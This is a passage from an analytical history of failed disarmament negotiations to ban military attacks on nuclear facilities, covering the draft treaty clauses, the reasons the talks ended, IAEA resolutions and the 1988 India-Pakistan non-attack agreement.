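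It also left the limits for reactors and stores slightly inconsistent. Scaling down Lidgard's figure for the fuel of a large power station, in proportion to heat output, gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ Bq for a 10-megawatt reactor and a tenth of that for a 1-megawatt reactor. The limit of 10¹⁷ Bq for stores therefore matched the 10-megawatt limit for reactors. With a 1-megawatt limit, the treaty would have protected some reactors containing far less radioactivity than stores that it left out.

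In 1987 the IAEA's member states authorised its Director General to carry out studies for the Conference on request, and he offered to do so in February 1988. The Conference's Secretary-General replied in July that the Conference appreciated the offer and would keep it under review. By August 1991 the IAEA had heard nothing more. A study could have shown what a release from a 1-megawatt or a 10-megawatt reactor would do, but the Conference would still have had to choose between the two figures. That choice decided whether the small research reactors of developing countries would be protected, the question that had divided the Conference since 1982.

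### The register

The UN Secretary-General would be the treaty's depositary and keep the register. A government that wanted a facility on it would send him the facility's type, its exact location and detailed specifications to show that it met the criteria. He would check this information against IAEA documents as far as possible, or by other means, including a visit by experts if necessary. He could make an agreement with the IAEA for these checks and would keep a list of experts for the visits. The requesting government would pay.

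In another version of the listing clause, the depositary would add the facility to the list and notify the other parties without waiting for the check. This would have protected a site sooner, for instance if war was close, but a government could have used it to gain protection for a building that was not a nuclear facility. Neither version let another party object to a listing before the depositary made it.

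The 1991 changes made the procedure more definite. According to the Conference on Disarmament's report for that year, the depositary would compile a comprehensive register from the parties' initial declarations, then send every party a certified copy soon after the treaty entered into force and updated copies at intervals. The drafters left the number of days and the length of the intervals blank, and both were still blank in 1992.

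As in Sweden's 1984 text, the checks would not have covered a facility's purpose unless the drafters turned the footnote about peaceful purposes into a rule. By 1990, a state could also choose to mark its registered sites. The 1987 record had contained four versions of this clause, including one that required the other parties' consent.

### Complaints and fact-finding

In 1990 the group still had two versions of the right to complain to the depositary. One let any party complain that another had broken the treaty. The other limited the right to a party that believed someone had attacked, or was threatening, a facility on its own territory. The 1991 revision kept the broader version, which was sensible for a treaty about radioactivity, since a country downwind of a bombed reactor may suffer as much as the one that owns it.

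In 1991 the group added a clause under which parties would first make every possible effort to consult each other. After a complaint, the depositary would start an investigation within a number of days that the drafters again left blank. They continued to disagree about whether the investigation had to include a visit. In one version it "may" include a mission to the damaged facility and to any other appropriate site, and in the other it "shall". The other sites could have included the attacker's airfields, so some governments might have preferred to keep the visit optional.

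Parties would cooperate with the investigation and receive its results. From 1991 the draft also required the depositary to send the report to the Security Council and the General Assembly. A conference of all the parties would then meet, either at once or at a party's request. In one version it would consider "possible courses of action", and in the other it would "adopt such measures as may be appropriate". Neither version listed any measures or specified how many votes the conference would need to adopt them.

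One clause would have required parties to provide or support assistance to any party harmed by a violation. Some delegations thought this covered only radiological damage. Others wanted to include harm from attacks by states outside the treaty, and others wanted no obligation at all. A 1983 suggestion would have required the attacker to pay compensation, but the draft articles had no such clause.

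The investigators could have established what had happened. But unless the treaty linked protection to a facility's purpose, they could not have answered an attacker's claim that the site had been making weapons.

### Three clauses on safeguards

The record had three versions of the role of IAEA safeguards, and no treaty could have contained them all:

- Continued safeguards at a facility would be an essential part of the arrangements for verifying that it was "a peaceful nuclear facility within the meaning of the Treaty".
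- Safeguards would determine whether a facility was, and remained, such a facility.
- Safeguards would be "of no relevance" to verifying whether parties complied with the treaty.

If safeguards were only part of the arrangements, other evidence could also count. If they determined the matter, a facility without them could never qualify as peaceful, which would have excluded many plants in India, Pakistan and Israel, and most of those in the nuclear powers. If they were irrelevant, the owner would not have to prove a peaceful purpose, and only the attacker's conduct would matter. This last version was the most consistent with the rest of the text, because the other two provided ways to verify that a facility was peaceful, which neither definition of a facility required.

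One footnote recorded the view of some delegations that safeguards could verify only that nuclear material remained in peaceful use, not that a facility was peaceful. This was accurate, because inspectors count material, and a reactor whose material is fully accounted for may still supply electricity to an arms factory. Another footnote recorded the view that safeguards were irrelevant to the treaty's objectives and that any reference to them belonged in the rules for the register. That would have moved the argument to peacetime, when the depositary could settle a facility's status before anyone had a motive to bomb it.

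Horibe thinks the question of inspection was one of the hardest parts of the draft to reconcile. States outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not accept inspection as a condition of protection, and other governments would not promise to spare plants that nobody could inspect.

The criteria also left the role of IAEA safeguards unclear. One sentence read, in effect, that facilities of the defined types under safeguards "are covered" by the treaty, and the drafters called this an "additional specification". This could have meant that a facility had to be under safeguards as well as meet the size threshold, or that safeguards alone were enough, even for a reactor that was below the threshold or had never started.

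### One complete package, and an objection from the UN Charter

Picking one version of each article would not simply produce a working treaty, because the versions depended on each other. Some delegations explained in a footnote that the release clause, the register definition, the size criteria, the register procedures with prior checking, and the optional marking belonged together. They described these as "one complete and consistent set of elements", built on the mass destruction criterion.

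The package was coherent. It covered only large sources of radioactivity and banned only attacks that released radioactivity. It left out the broad definition of an attack, the safeguards sentence and all the clauses on complaints. Omitting the definition made sense, since the release itself would show that someone had broken the treaty. The lack of a complaints procedure is harder to explain, though the delegations may have thought they already agreed on those clauses and could add them later.

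In 1987 other delegations repeated the objections of 1982 that thresholds would legitimise attacks on smaller facilities and discriminate against developing countries. They also said that existing law protected nuclear facilities regardless of size, so a treaty with thresholds would weaken the protection it was meant to strengthen.

One delegation objected on legal grounds that the criteria seemed incompatible with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the use of force. It called this ban a rule of *jus cogens*, meaning a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside and any treaty that conflicts with it is void. The delegation reasoned that if every armed attack on another state is already unlawful, governments should not write a treaty that seems to make the lawfulness of bombing a reactor depend on its power output.

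The objection is legally weak. A government that promises not to attack large reactors does not gain permission to attack small ones. The draft also stated that it did not affect the parties' obligations under other relevant international instruments, which include the Charter. The treaty would have added to the Charter's protection of some facilities without reducing its protection of the rest.

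The political argument was stronger. After a raid on a small reactor, the attacker could have pointed out that the world's governments had considered protecting such reactors and decided against it. A clause preserving existing obligations would have answered this in court, but few governments expected such a case to get there. The delegation preferred to drop the release clause, the criteria and the definition of an attack, which would have left the simple and much wider bans that other governments had refused since 1982.

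### Five sites under three clauses

Five sites show what the choice between the clauses meant in practice. Governments bombed three of them: Osirak, the unfinished Bushehr power station in Iran, and the small working research reactor at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, which the American-led coalition struck in 1991. The other two are an enrichment plant holding 1,000 tonnes of uranium and the 1,000-megawatt power station from Lidgard's 1981 speech.

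The table assumes that both sides had joined the treaty, that the owner had registered every site it could, and that the register definition was combined with the listed-facilities and release clauses. The activity given for the power station is Lidgard's figure for fuel a month after removal. The Tuwaitha figure is an estimate, scaled down from Lidgard's in proportion to heat output. The true Tuwaitha figure was probably lower, because a research reactor seldom runs as steadily as a power station. The figure for the enrichment plant is based on the activity of natural uranium.

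| Site | Design heat output | Radioactivity | Would the listed-facilities clause forbid an attack? | Would the all-facilities clause? | Would the release clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | About 40 MW | Almost none | No | Yes | No |
| Bushehr, 1984 to 1988 | Over 3,000 MW | Almost none | No | Arguably | No |
| Small reactor at Tuwaitha, 1991 | About 5 MW | Up to 6 × 10¹⁶ Bq | Yes at the 1 MW threshold, no at 10 MW | Yes | Only at the 1 MW threshold, and if radioactivity escaped |
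| Enrichment plant | Not a reactor | 2.5 × 10¹³ Bq | No | Yes | No |
| Large power station | About 3,000 MW | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ Bq | Yes | Yes | If radioactivity escaped |

Osirak and Bushehr were both large enough for the register, but neither had reached criticality. Even the all-facilities clause might not have covered Bushehr, because the broad definition did not mention construction and an attacker could have argued that a half-built reactor was only a building. In 1990 the IAEA's members discussed installations "whether under construction or in operation", but Group B never added such wording.

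The enrichment plant would have fallen short of the threshold for stores by a factor of 4,000. Adding enrichment plants to the list, as the footnote suggested, would have achieved nothing without a different kind of criterion for them, such as whether they were under safeguards or how much uranium they could enrich.

With a 10-megawatt threshold, the listed-facilities and release clauses would have protected none of the three sites that governments had bombed. With a 1-megawatt threshold, they could have protected one. Supporters of the mass destruction criterion could reply that this was no defect, since the treaty was meant to prevent mass destruction and none of these attacks caused it. That is a fair reply, but it also shows that the all-facilities clause would have required governments to give up attacks they were making, rather than ones they had not yet made, as the narrower clauses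 did.

The disputed safeguards sentence could have changed the result for Osirak, which was under IAEA safeguards but had never run. If safeguards alone were enough for coverage, the listed-facilities clause would have forbidden the Israeli strike. If safeguards were a further condition, the sentence would have made no difference to Osirak and would have removed protection from reactors without safeguards.

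Israel's reactor at Dimona was one of those. It had run since the 1960s, exceeded 10 megawatts, and had probably produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. If the treaty had no rule about safeguards or peaceful purpose, Israel could have registered Dimona if it was willing to give the depositary details of the reactor to check. The treaty would then have protected Dimona while leaving Iraq's safeguarded reactor unprotected until it started up. Israel and Iraq were not members of the Conference, but both asked to take part in the committee's work in 1991, and the Conference admitted them.

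### The parallel draft on radiological weapons

Group A's text was closer to a treaty than Group B's. It was titled "Draft articles" in the final report, while Group B's was titled only "Possible elements". Group A's text had a preamble and rules for amendments and review conferences, all of which Group B's lacked. It also had a fuller procedure for complaints, with a committee of experts to establish the facts.

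Some old disputes remained. The drafters had two rival definitions of the weapon, some delegations opposed the clause exempting nuclear explosives, and others objected to the draft's commitment to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. In one version of the main promise, parties would never deliberately disseminate radioactive material, including waste, "for the purpose of" causing harm by radiation. Like paragraph III of the joint proposal, this wording left most of the attacks that concerned Group B outside the weapons treaty, so Group A could finish its text without taking a position on them.

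## The end of the talks in 1992 and 1993, and why they failed

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and on 17 January 1991 a coalition led by the United States began bombing Iraq to force its army out. Within days the coalition hit the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where Israel had destroyed the Osirak reactor ten years earlier. Two smaller research reactors remained there, both under IAEA safeguards. Their outputs were 5 megawatts and 500 kilowatts, according to a note in Carnahan's *Protecting Nuclear Facilities from Military Attack* (1992).

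Unlike Osirak and Bushehr, these reactors had been running, but Carnahan reports that little or no radioactivity escaped. This may be partly because Iraq rushed to move nuclear material as the deadline for leaving Kuwait approached, according to a press report he cites. He argued that Article 56 would not have prohibited the attack even if it had covered research reactors, because so little escaped. But commanders must apply the article before they attack, when they can only judge what might escape. They could still have concluded that the attack was lawful, since the larger reactor held at most about a two-hundredth of the radioactivity released at Chernobyl.

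The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Osirak in 1981, but before the 1991 war it authorised the coalition to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait. *Nucleonics Week*, a trade newsletter that Carnahan cites, reported that the coalition's bombing had provoked no debate about safeguards.

The broader versions of the draft ban would have forbidden the attack on the larger reactor, with no exception for wars authorised by the Security Council. Britain, France and the United States would have had to accept a rule against an attack their own coalition had just carried out.

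After the ceasefire, inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly trying to make nuclear weapons. By July 1991 they had discovered four plants for enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate isotopes. The IAEA's governing board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement that month, and the Security Council condemned the breach in August. Iraq had also extracted about five grams of plutonium, part of it from safeguarded reactor fuel. A bomb takes several kilograms, and Carnahan thought the extraction was a laboratory experiment.

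Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the bombing heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants, but that many bombs missed and other plants escaped damage partly because the Americans did not know about them. The coalition had therefore hit declared reactors that contributed little to the weapons programme and missed some of the secret sites. The treaty's register would not have protected the secret plants, because Iraq would have had to reveal them to list them.

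Even so, the discoveries probably damaged the case for a ban. Some governments wanted to protect facilities because they were under safeguards, and Iraq had accepted safeguards while hiding a weapons programme. Iraq had also campaigned for a ban as recently as 1989.

The war's effect on the talks is harder to establish. The committee's 1992 report does not mention it, and the rival versions of the main promise had not changed since 1990. Supporters of a ban could have argued that the bombing showed how badly it was needed. But the governments that had carried out the bombing could block any text, and they now had a recent example of a lawful war in which they had wanted to attack reactors.

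### The committee lapses

The committee met four times between March and July 1992, under Sergei Batsanov of Russia. The members of the Conference on Disarmament were trying to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention that year, so the other committees cut back their work to make time for it. Members agreed that this should not set a precedent.

In its last report, the radiological weapons committee acknowledged "different approaches which continue to exist" on both radiological weapons and attacks on nuclear facilities. It asked the Conference to set it up again at the start of 1993 and to give it guidance on reviewing how it organised its work. The committees on outer space and on security guarantees also wanted to continue in 1993, but neither asked for such guidance. By then the radiological weapons committee had tried both separate groups and a single negotiation, and it had no new method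 to suggest.

The Conference never set up its committee on radiological weapons again. A committee lasted one session unless members renewed it, so nobody had to propose ending the talks. According to Zaleski, members changed the way they adopted the agenda in 1993, simplified their programme and concentrated on a nuclear test ban, outer space, security guarantees and openness about conventional arms. Horibe explains that the Conference dropped radiological weapons from its priorities so that it could move smoothly from the chemical weapons treaty to its next one.

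Disarmament Diplomacy (1996), a monthly review of arms control, recorded that radiological weapons were still item 6 on the agenda in January 1996. Lars Norberg, the Swedish ambassador, had consulted members about the agenda in 1994 and named four controversial items, which did not include radiological weapons. Frank Blackaby, a former director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in the same issue of the review that the Conference faced "an almost entirely blank agenda" once it had finished the test ban. Members could leave radiological weapons on the agenda because none of them expected to act on the subject.

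Germany tried to revive the subject in 2002, when it held the presidency of the Conference. It circulated a two-page discussion paper, *Radiological weapons* (2002), usually known as CD/1681. UN records date it to 22 August, while Zaleski gives 15 August. Germany was worried about terrorists using a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. The one attempt to use such material had been in November 1995, when Chechen militants left a small amount of caesium-137 in a Moscow park. They did not disperse it, and Zaleski says its purpose was to create panic.

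Germany wanted any new effort to support the work of the IAEA and national regulators against theft and sabotage, not simply to resume the 1992 talks. It also did not want to distract members from ending the Conference's wider deadlock. Zaleski's summary of the paper includes nothing about military attacks on reactors. By then the subject had returned because of the danger that terrorists might make a weapon, and Sweden's proposal had dropped out of the discussion.

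No one followed up on the paper. Members discussed radiological weapons again in 2006 and informally from 2007, without result. Horibe writes that they have never returned to the subject of a ban on attacks.

### The consensus rule and the amount of detail

The consensus rule alone cannot explain why the Conference's members did not agree to ban attacks, because they finished the Chemical Weapons Convention under the same rule in 1992.

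The consensus rule let a single state block a treaty in Geneva, as India did with the test ban treaty in 1996. Australia then took that text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but India has never signed the treaty and it is still not in force. Supporters of a ban on attacks could not have done the same, because they had no finished text. Even with one, a vote would not have bound the governments that objected, and those could have included the states most likely to bomb a reactor.

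Ryukichi Imai, Japan's ambassador to the Conference, saw a different danger in 1987, the year the drafters started writing clauses on attacks. Horibe quotes him as saying, in a personal capacity, that the ban was an important idea and that governments should somehow make it an internationally recognised principle. But Imai said negotiators needed to understand that once they began working out the legal and technical points, complicated problems would arise and get out of control. Horibe considers this warning an important lesson of the talks.

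The record partly supports him. By 1992 the drafters had written two alternative limits for gamma-ray sources, while some governments still doubted that any new rule was necessary. But detail had not prevented agreement on the chemical weapons convention, which ran to more than 170 pages in the Conference's report. Its drafters could settle the details because they had agreed to ban all chemical weapons. The drafters of the rules on attacks had no common aim, so their disagreement came up again with each detail.

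Shorter wording might not have helped either. The simplest promise in the draft, never to attack or threaten any nuclear facility, also asked governments to give up the most. A general principle of the kind Imai preferred might have been easier to adopt because governments could have read it in different ways, but they would then have argued about its meaning after the next raid. India and Pakistan signed a short ban in 1988, but they had only each other's facilities to consider.

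### Linkage

Horibe concludes that governments never settled whether to deal with attacks on nuclear facilities in the radiological weapons treaty or elsewhere, that the drafting went slowly, and that governments gave the subject less and less priority.

Linkage took up much of the committee's time from 1982 to 1986, but it was probably not the main obstacle to a ban. In the years with separate groups, members could work on a ban without first settling linkage, yet Group B still ended with three incompatible versions of the ban's main promise.

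Horibe's explanation is plausible for Group A, because dividing the talks into separate groups did not settle the question of linkage. Delegations reserved their positions on it in the 1990 record and again in 1992. A government that wanted a single treaty therefore had a reason to delay Group A, and one that disliked a ban could take part in Group B without risk. The explanation is weaker for Group B. Supporters of a ban had good reason to agree on a text quickly, since a finished draft would have made it harder for other governments to leave the subject out, but they could not agree among themselves.

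Linking the two issues probably did more damage to the radiological weapons treaty than to the ban on attacks. Without Sweden's proposal, the two superpowers might have repeated their success with the Environmental Modification Convention. They would still have had to deal with Brazil and others over nuclear disarmament, which Group A was still arguing about in 1992.

### A weapon nobody had

Zaleski suggests that the Conference, after years of negotiating a ban on "non-existing weapons", seriously reconsider whether to keep the item on its agenda. He points to the Environmental Modification Convention and the 1971 Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. He writes that governments soon shelved both and practically forgot them after a few review conferences.

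These examples also show that governments can conclude treaties about weapons they don't have or want, so the absence of radiological weapons did not make agreement impossible. But it also meant that members lost little by letting the negotiation fail, and it gave the Group of 21 a reason to insist that the treaty do something more useful.

Governments had bombed nuclear facilities repeatedly since 1980, and there was also a risk in Europe. Horibe notes that after Slovenia and Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991, fighting came within a few kilometres of the Krško nuclear power station, near the border between them. A Yugoslav diplomat coordinated Group A the following year. A rule about reactors in wartime was clearly relevant, so its low priority must mean that governments cared more about other subjects.

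Low priority helps explain why the talks ended when they did. In 1992 the Conference needed its time for chemical weapons. From 1993 it had a real prospect of negotiating a test ban, which the Group of 21 had wanted above everything else since 1980, even though it had also done the most to keep the proposed ban on attacks alive. The end of the Cold War may also have mattered, because Sweden had based part of its case on the danger of a European war fought among nuclear power stations. But low priority cannot explain why four sessions of drafting between 1987 and 1990, before the chemical weapons talks crowded out other work, also produced no agreement.

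### Which sites, and whether safeguards settle the matter

Delegations disagreed about which facilities to protect under every procedure they tried. They argued about it in the exploratory meetings of 1982, in both periods with separate groups, and when they discussed everything together. Zaleski reports that they still had not agreed in 1992. The disagreement therefore explains more of the talks' history than linkage does.

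The governments that wanted a ban also disagreed about its purpose. Some feared fallout, while others wanted to protect peaceful programmes. The strikes on Osirak and Tuwaitha made a compromise harder, because a narrow ban would have left out the kind of site that governments were bombing.

Some Western governments had another reason to dislike the release clause, since their reactors had stronger containments. Carnahan cites American tests suggesting that a jet fighter could crash into an American nuclear plant without penetrating its containment. Early models of a common Soviet reactor, the VVER-440, had no protection against earthquakes or aircraft crashes, and impurities in the steel had made their pressure vessels brittle. This objection was not a fundamental obstacle, though, because the listed-facilities clause would have met it.

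The dispute over safeguards was part of the same problem. States outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty refused to make inspection a condition of protection, and governments that feared a neighbour's programme had reason to doubt what inspectors could detect. Carnahan notes that the IAEA assumed a state could turn fresh plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal into a weapon in seven to ten days, compared with about a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Inspectors who came every few weeks might discover a diversion of either metal too late.

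According to Carnahan, Israel may have decided to strike in 1981 partly because most of the French technicians at Osirak had left during Iraq's war with Iran. They had been an extra guarantee that nobody would divert the fuel. By 1991, Iraq's secret plants had given such doubts about Iraq a much firmer basis.

This dispute made a broad treaty very unlikely, but it did not rule out every treaty, because the package based on the mass destruction criterion did not depend on safeguards.

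Disagreement alone does not explain why nobody compromised. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention also fought over inspections, but they reached an agreement. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up using chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once the convention was in force. No government that had bombed a reactor made a comparable offer about nuclear facilities.

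### How far the United States was responsible

The United States objected to the existing law as well as to Sweden's plan. In January 1987 President Reagan sent the Senate Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, but refused to submit Protocol I, mainly because of the status it gave to guerrilla fighters and wars of national liberation. Separately, Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said that year that the United States did not support Article 56 of Protocol I and did not regard it as customary law.

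The United States essentially objected that Article 56 protects some military targets that a commander could attack under the general rule of proportionality. It was therefore unlikely to accept the draft ban on attacks, which lacked even the exceptions in Article 56.

American opinion was not uniform. In 1991, George Aldrich, who had been the chief American negotiator of Protocol I, published a reply to the Reagan administration's arguments, including those about Article 56.

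In 1989 Iraq submitted a draft resolution on banning attacks to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and the United States voted against it. Iraq was an awkward sponsor because it had been bombing Bushehr until the year before, but Horibe reports that the United States gave a different reason for its vote. It left open whether new legal measures were necessary and said the Assembly should not prejudge the outcome in Geneva. This committed the United States to very little, since it was one of the governments that could prevent an agreement there.

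Horibe gives a more favourable account, writing that the United States did not necessarily reject a stronger rule and that no state denied the need for one. This is too generous. Delegations were still reserving their positions on that need in 1992, which meant they had neither denied nor accepted it.

The United States was the most powerful sceptic. If it had supported a ban, other Western governments might have followed, but the dispute over whether the ban should be narrow or broad would have remained. The Conference would have had a coherent draft if the Group of 21 had accepted the narrow package, but nothing in the record shows that the United States would have agreed to it. Either American scepticism or the dispute over scope was enough to prevent a treaty.

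The narrow package was probably the closest the Conference came to a ban, because few governments wanted to cause the radioactive releases it would have prohibited. The broader versions would have protected sites that some governments wanted to be free to bomb, but a ban without those sites was much less valuable to the countries that owned them.

Horibe doubts that the Conference can produce such a rule, because it has negotiated no treaty since 1996. She recommends choosing the forum carefully, because members of a large one tend to bring in nuclear disarmament and safeguards. Neighbouring states could make agreements among themselves, or like-minded governments could settle their differences before approaching the rest. Such a group would find it easier to agree on a list of facilities. But if it included only governments that did not intend to attack one another's reactors, its agreement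 would change little until others joined.

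## Rules agreed in other forums, 1981 to 2009

While the drafters in Geneva argued about scope and safeguards, governments also addressed attacks on nuclear facilities in other forums. The IAEA's members passed several resolutions against such attacks. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and African states included a ban in the treaty making the continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Only the India-Pakistan agreement and the African treaty created legal obligations.

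### The IAEA resolutions of the 1980s

Every IAEA member has a vote in the agency's General Conference, which meets once a year and decides most questions by simple majority, so a single government could not block a resolution the way it could in Geneva. But the General Conference can only make recommendations to member states, except on the agency's own business, such as its budget.

Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency first responded to the Osirak raid by punishing Israel. In resolution 381 of September 1981 they described the raid as an attack on the agency and its safeguards and suspended technical assistance to Israel. A year later a narrow majority rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States took no part in the agency's work for several months.

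In 1983 IAEA members discussed a general rule against attacks on nuclear installations. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1984) lists this item separately from the Israeli raid, which was on the agenda the same afternoon. The IAEA (1983) circulated the draft, translated from Spanish, on 13 October, and members adopted it as resolution 407 the next day. The resolution declared that all armed attacks on nuclear installations devoted to peaceful purposes "should be explicitly prohibited", which implied that no such prohibition yet existed. It also urged governments to work for binding rules through "competent international organs".

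In 1984 the Director General told them what the delegates in Geneva had discussed. The IAEA did not start any negotiations itself.

Members went further on 27 September 1985, when they adopted resolution 444. They considered that any armed attack on or threat against a peaceful nuclear facility "constitutes a violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter", of international law and of the agency's Statute. They also declared that the agency would examine any such attack.

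Taken literally, this ruled out bombing an enemy's reactor even in lawful self-defence. In the Charter, however, "armed attack" means the act that gives the victim a right of self-defence. If the resolution used the words in that sense, it only restated existing law. Members evidently thought the question was still open, since in the same resolution they urged the "prompt adoption" of binding rules. Governments could still cite resolution 444 as evidence of a customary rule, but customary law also depends on how states behave, and Iraq was bombing Bushehr at the time.

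After Chernobyl the emphasis shifted to fallout. In resolution 475 of 25 September 1987, IAEA members said they were convinced of the need to ban attacks on installations from which serious radioactive releases could occur. The resolution's title no longer mentioned peaceful purposes. The IAEA had thus endorsed both aims that divided the Geneva delegations, first protecting peaceful programmes and then preventing releases. Its members did not have to choose between them because they were not drawing up a list of facilities.

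### The vote of 1990

In 1989, according to the IAEA, its members put attacks on nuclear installations on the next year's agenda, under a title that covered those "under construction or in operation". Iran, whose unfinished Bushehr station Iraq had bombed, then drafted a resolution.

Iran's draft said that an attack or threat of attack on a "safeguarded" facility would create a situation requiring immediate action by the Security Council. Most of the debate was about India's proposal to replace "safeguarded" with "peaceful". According to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1990), India's delegate argued that a radioactive release was just as dangerous whether or not the plant was under safeguards. This was a good argument for a rule about fallout, but someone would have had to decide which plants were peaceful, and India offered no alternative test.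 Egypt replied that all non-military installations were supposed to be under safeguards, and the Netherlands threatened to withdraw its support if the change went through.

India's amendment lost by 10 votes to 55, with 15 abstentions. Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil, which like India had plants without safeguards, voted for it. Members then adopted the draft as resolution 533 by 46 votes to 7, with 28 abstentions. Argentina and Brazil, which had sponsored earlier resolutions, voted against it. Cuba and Chile abstained because the resolution covered only safeguarded facilities.

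The United States and France also voted against the resolution, but because they considered the agency the wrong forum. Richard Kennedy, the American delegate, said it had neither the competence nor the mandate to discuss the military, legal and political questions, which belonged to the Security Council or the Conference on Disarmament. He called the repeated attempts to raise the subject in Vienna a "divisive distraction" from nuclear safety. His position would in practice have moved the question to bodies where the United States could block a decision.

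Sweden voted for the resolution, mainly because it treated Geneva as the right forum and did not put the subject on the next year's agenda. Hungary thought the poor progress in Geneva was a reason to try harder everywhere. The Netherlands suggested a diplomatic conference on the Additional Protocols, or regional measures, as other routes. In the resolution, members appealed to the states negotiating in Geneva to "overcome their differences".

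Iraq voted in favour but entered a reservation about the words "under construction". Its delegate said that "nuclear facility" had a settled meaning in safeguards practice and that these words were inconsistent with it. On his reading, the resolution would not have covered Bushehr.

That autumn the UN General Assembly considered a draft that recalled resolutions 444 and 475, and on 4 December it adopted a resolution on banning attacks. The IAEA's members had praised the Assembly's efforts in 1985. Each body encouraged the others, but Geneva was still the only place where anyone was drafting a treaty.

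### The resolutions in practice

Four months after the vote on resolution 533, the coalition bombed the reactors at Tuwaitha. The resolution covered them because they were under safeguards, but the Security Council, which was supposed to act against such an attack, had authorised the war. The Director General raised the bombing with the agency's governing board in February 1991, but the board did not discuss it.

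At the General Conference that September, Iraq's delegate, Al-Matooq, protested that the agency had done nothing when states that claimed to care about safeguards attacked safeguarded reactors, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Seventy-Fifth Meeting* (1991). He argued that the subject must be within the agency's competence, because the Security Council had just given it tasks in Iraq. But the agency could carry out inspections for the Council without having authority to judge a war.

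Carlton Stoiber, the American delegate, repeated that the agency was the wrong forum but defended the bombing. He said Iraq's research reactors were an appropriate military target because Iraq had been secretly seeking nuclear weapons and could have saved considerable time by using material from them. Safeguards could not settle this argument about the reactors' purpose to the attacker's satisfaction.

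The IAEA had more success with a letter. On 4 July 1991, as fighting came near the Krško power station, the acting Director General asked Yugoslavia's president to confirm that no military action would endanger the plant. Four days later the foreign ministry replied that the plant's inviolability and safety were a "continuing and undiminished concern". As of August, the IAEA knew of no damage to the plant. The letter may not have affected the fighting, but it got a written assurance from a government with forces in the area.

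The subject came up again in 2009, when Iran feared an Israeli strike on its facilities. The IAEA's *Record of the First Meeting* (2009) shows that the United States doubted whether the agency was the right place to discuss it but did not block the agenda item. The American delegate proposed adding a reference to peaceful purposes to the item's title. Iran had meant the item to cover every nuclear installation, because damage to any of them would release radiation, but was willing to accept the change. Members could not agree on new wording and kept the original title.

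In the plenary meeting, Iran proposed that the IAEA's Director General consider opening negotiations on a binding treaty under the agency's auspices. It also wanted the agency to help the victims of an attack, on the model of the two conventions on accident notification and assistance that governments adopted after Chernobyl. The non-aligned countries had called for a negotiated ban at their summit that July. According to the IAEA's record, Iran nevertheless decided not to submit a resolution, saying that any decision should be unanimous.

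Members instead endorsed a compromise statement by the session's president, which became the IAEA's *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009). In it they "noted" resolutions 444 and 533, recorded that they had discussed the issue thoroughly, and recognised the importance of safety and security. They did not repeat the call for binding rules or request any action. Syria regretted the lack of a resolution. Canada and Italy still argued that the subject belonged outside the agency, although nobody in Geneva had worked on a ban for seventeen years.

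### India and Pakistan

Horibe gives the India-Pakistan agreement as an example of a ban between neighbours. In the mid-1980s the press reported that India was considering a raid on Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment plant, possibly with Israeli help. In December 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia ul-Haq agreed orally not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Their governments signed a written agreement on 31 December 1988, which came into force in January 1991.

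The agreement has three short articles. Under Article I, each country must refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in" any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation or facility in the other. This would cover bombing, sabotage, and helping a third country carry out a raid. It would not cover threats, or accidents such as India's mistaken launch of a missile that landed in Pakistan in March 2022.

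The definition of a facility includes power and research reactors, plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and any other installation with nuclear fuel or material "in any form". It also includes places that store significant quantities of radioactive material. It sets no size threshold and does not require a facility to be peaceful, under safeguards or already in operation. Like the broad definition in Geneva, it could cover a store of nuclear warheads, though neither government was likely to tell the other where one was.

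Article II requires the two governments to tell each other the latitude and longitude of their facilities every 1 January, and whenever there is a change. They do not publish the lists. Article I covers "any" facility, so unlisted sites are protected too. But the ban covers only deliberate attacks on nuclear facilities, so an attacker that hit an unlisted site could claim it had not known the site was nuclear.

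Article III covers only ratification, and the agreement provides for no inspections, complaints procedure or penalties. Each government reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list in January 1992. Neither could do anything about the other's omission except complain or rely on its own intelligence.

India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, came close to war in 2002 and bombed each other's territory in 2019, and neither is known to have deliberately attacked a nuclear facility. The hardest test was the four days of fighting in May 2025, when Indian strikes hit several Pakistani air bases, including one at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills. Many analysts think Pakistan stores nuclear weapons in the hills. India's air force denied hitting them, though a satellite imagery analyst later reported an impact mark there. The IAEA said it knew of no radioactive release from any Pakistani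 facility. Because the lists are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the hills were on them.

On 1 January 2026 India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities for the thirty-fifth year in a row, even though India had suspended their treaty on sharing the Indus rivers. The agreement is not the only thing deterring attacks on these sites. Both countries have had nuclear weapons for most of that time, and an attack on a large reactor could bring retaliation or contaminate the attacker's own territory. But the exchange gives each side accurate coordinates to avoid, and gives a government that does not want to escalate a public reason to leave those sites off its target list.

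### The African treaty

The Treaty of Pelindaba bans nuclear weapons from Africa and its surrounding islands. African governments completed it in 1995 and opened it for signature in Cairo in April 1996. It came into force in 2009, according to *IAEA/General Conference* (2009), a leaked American cable published by WikiLeaks. More than forty states have joined.

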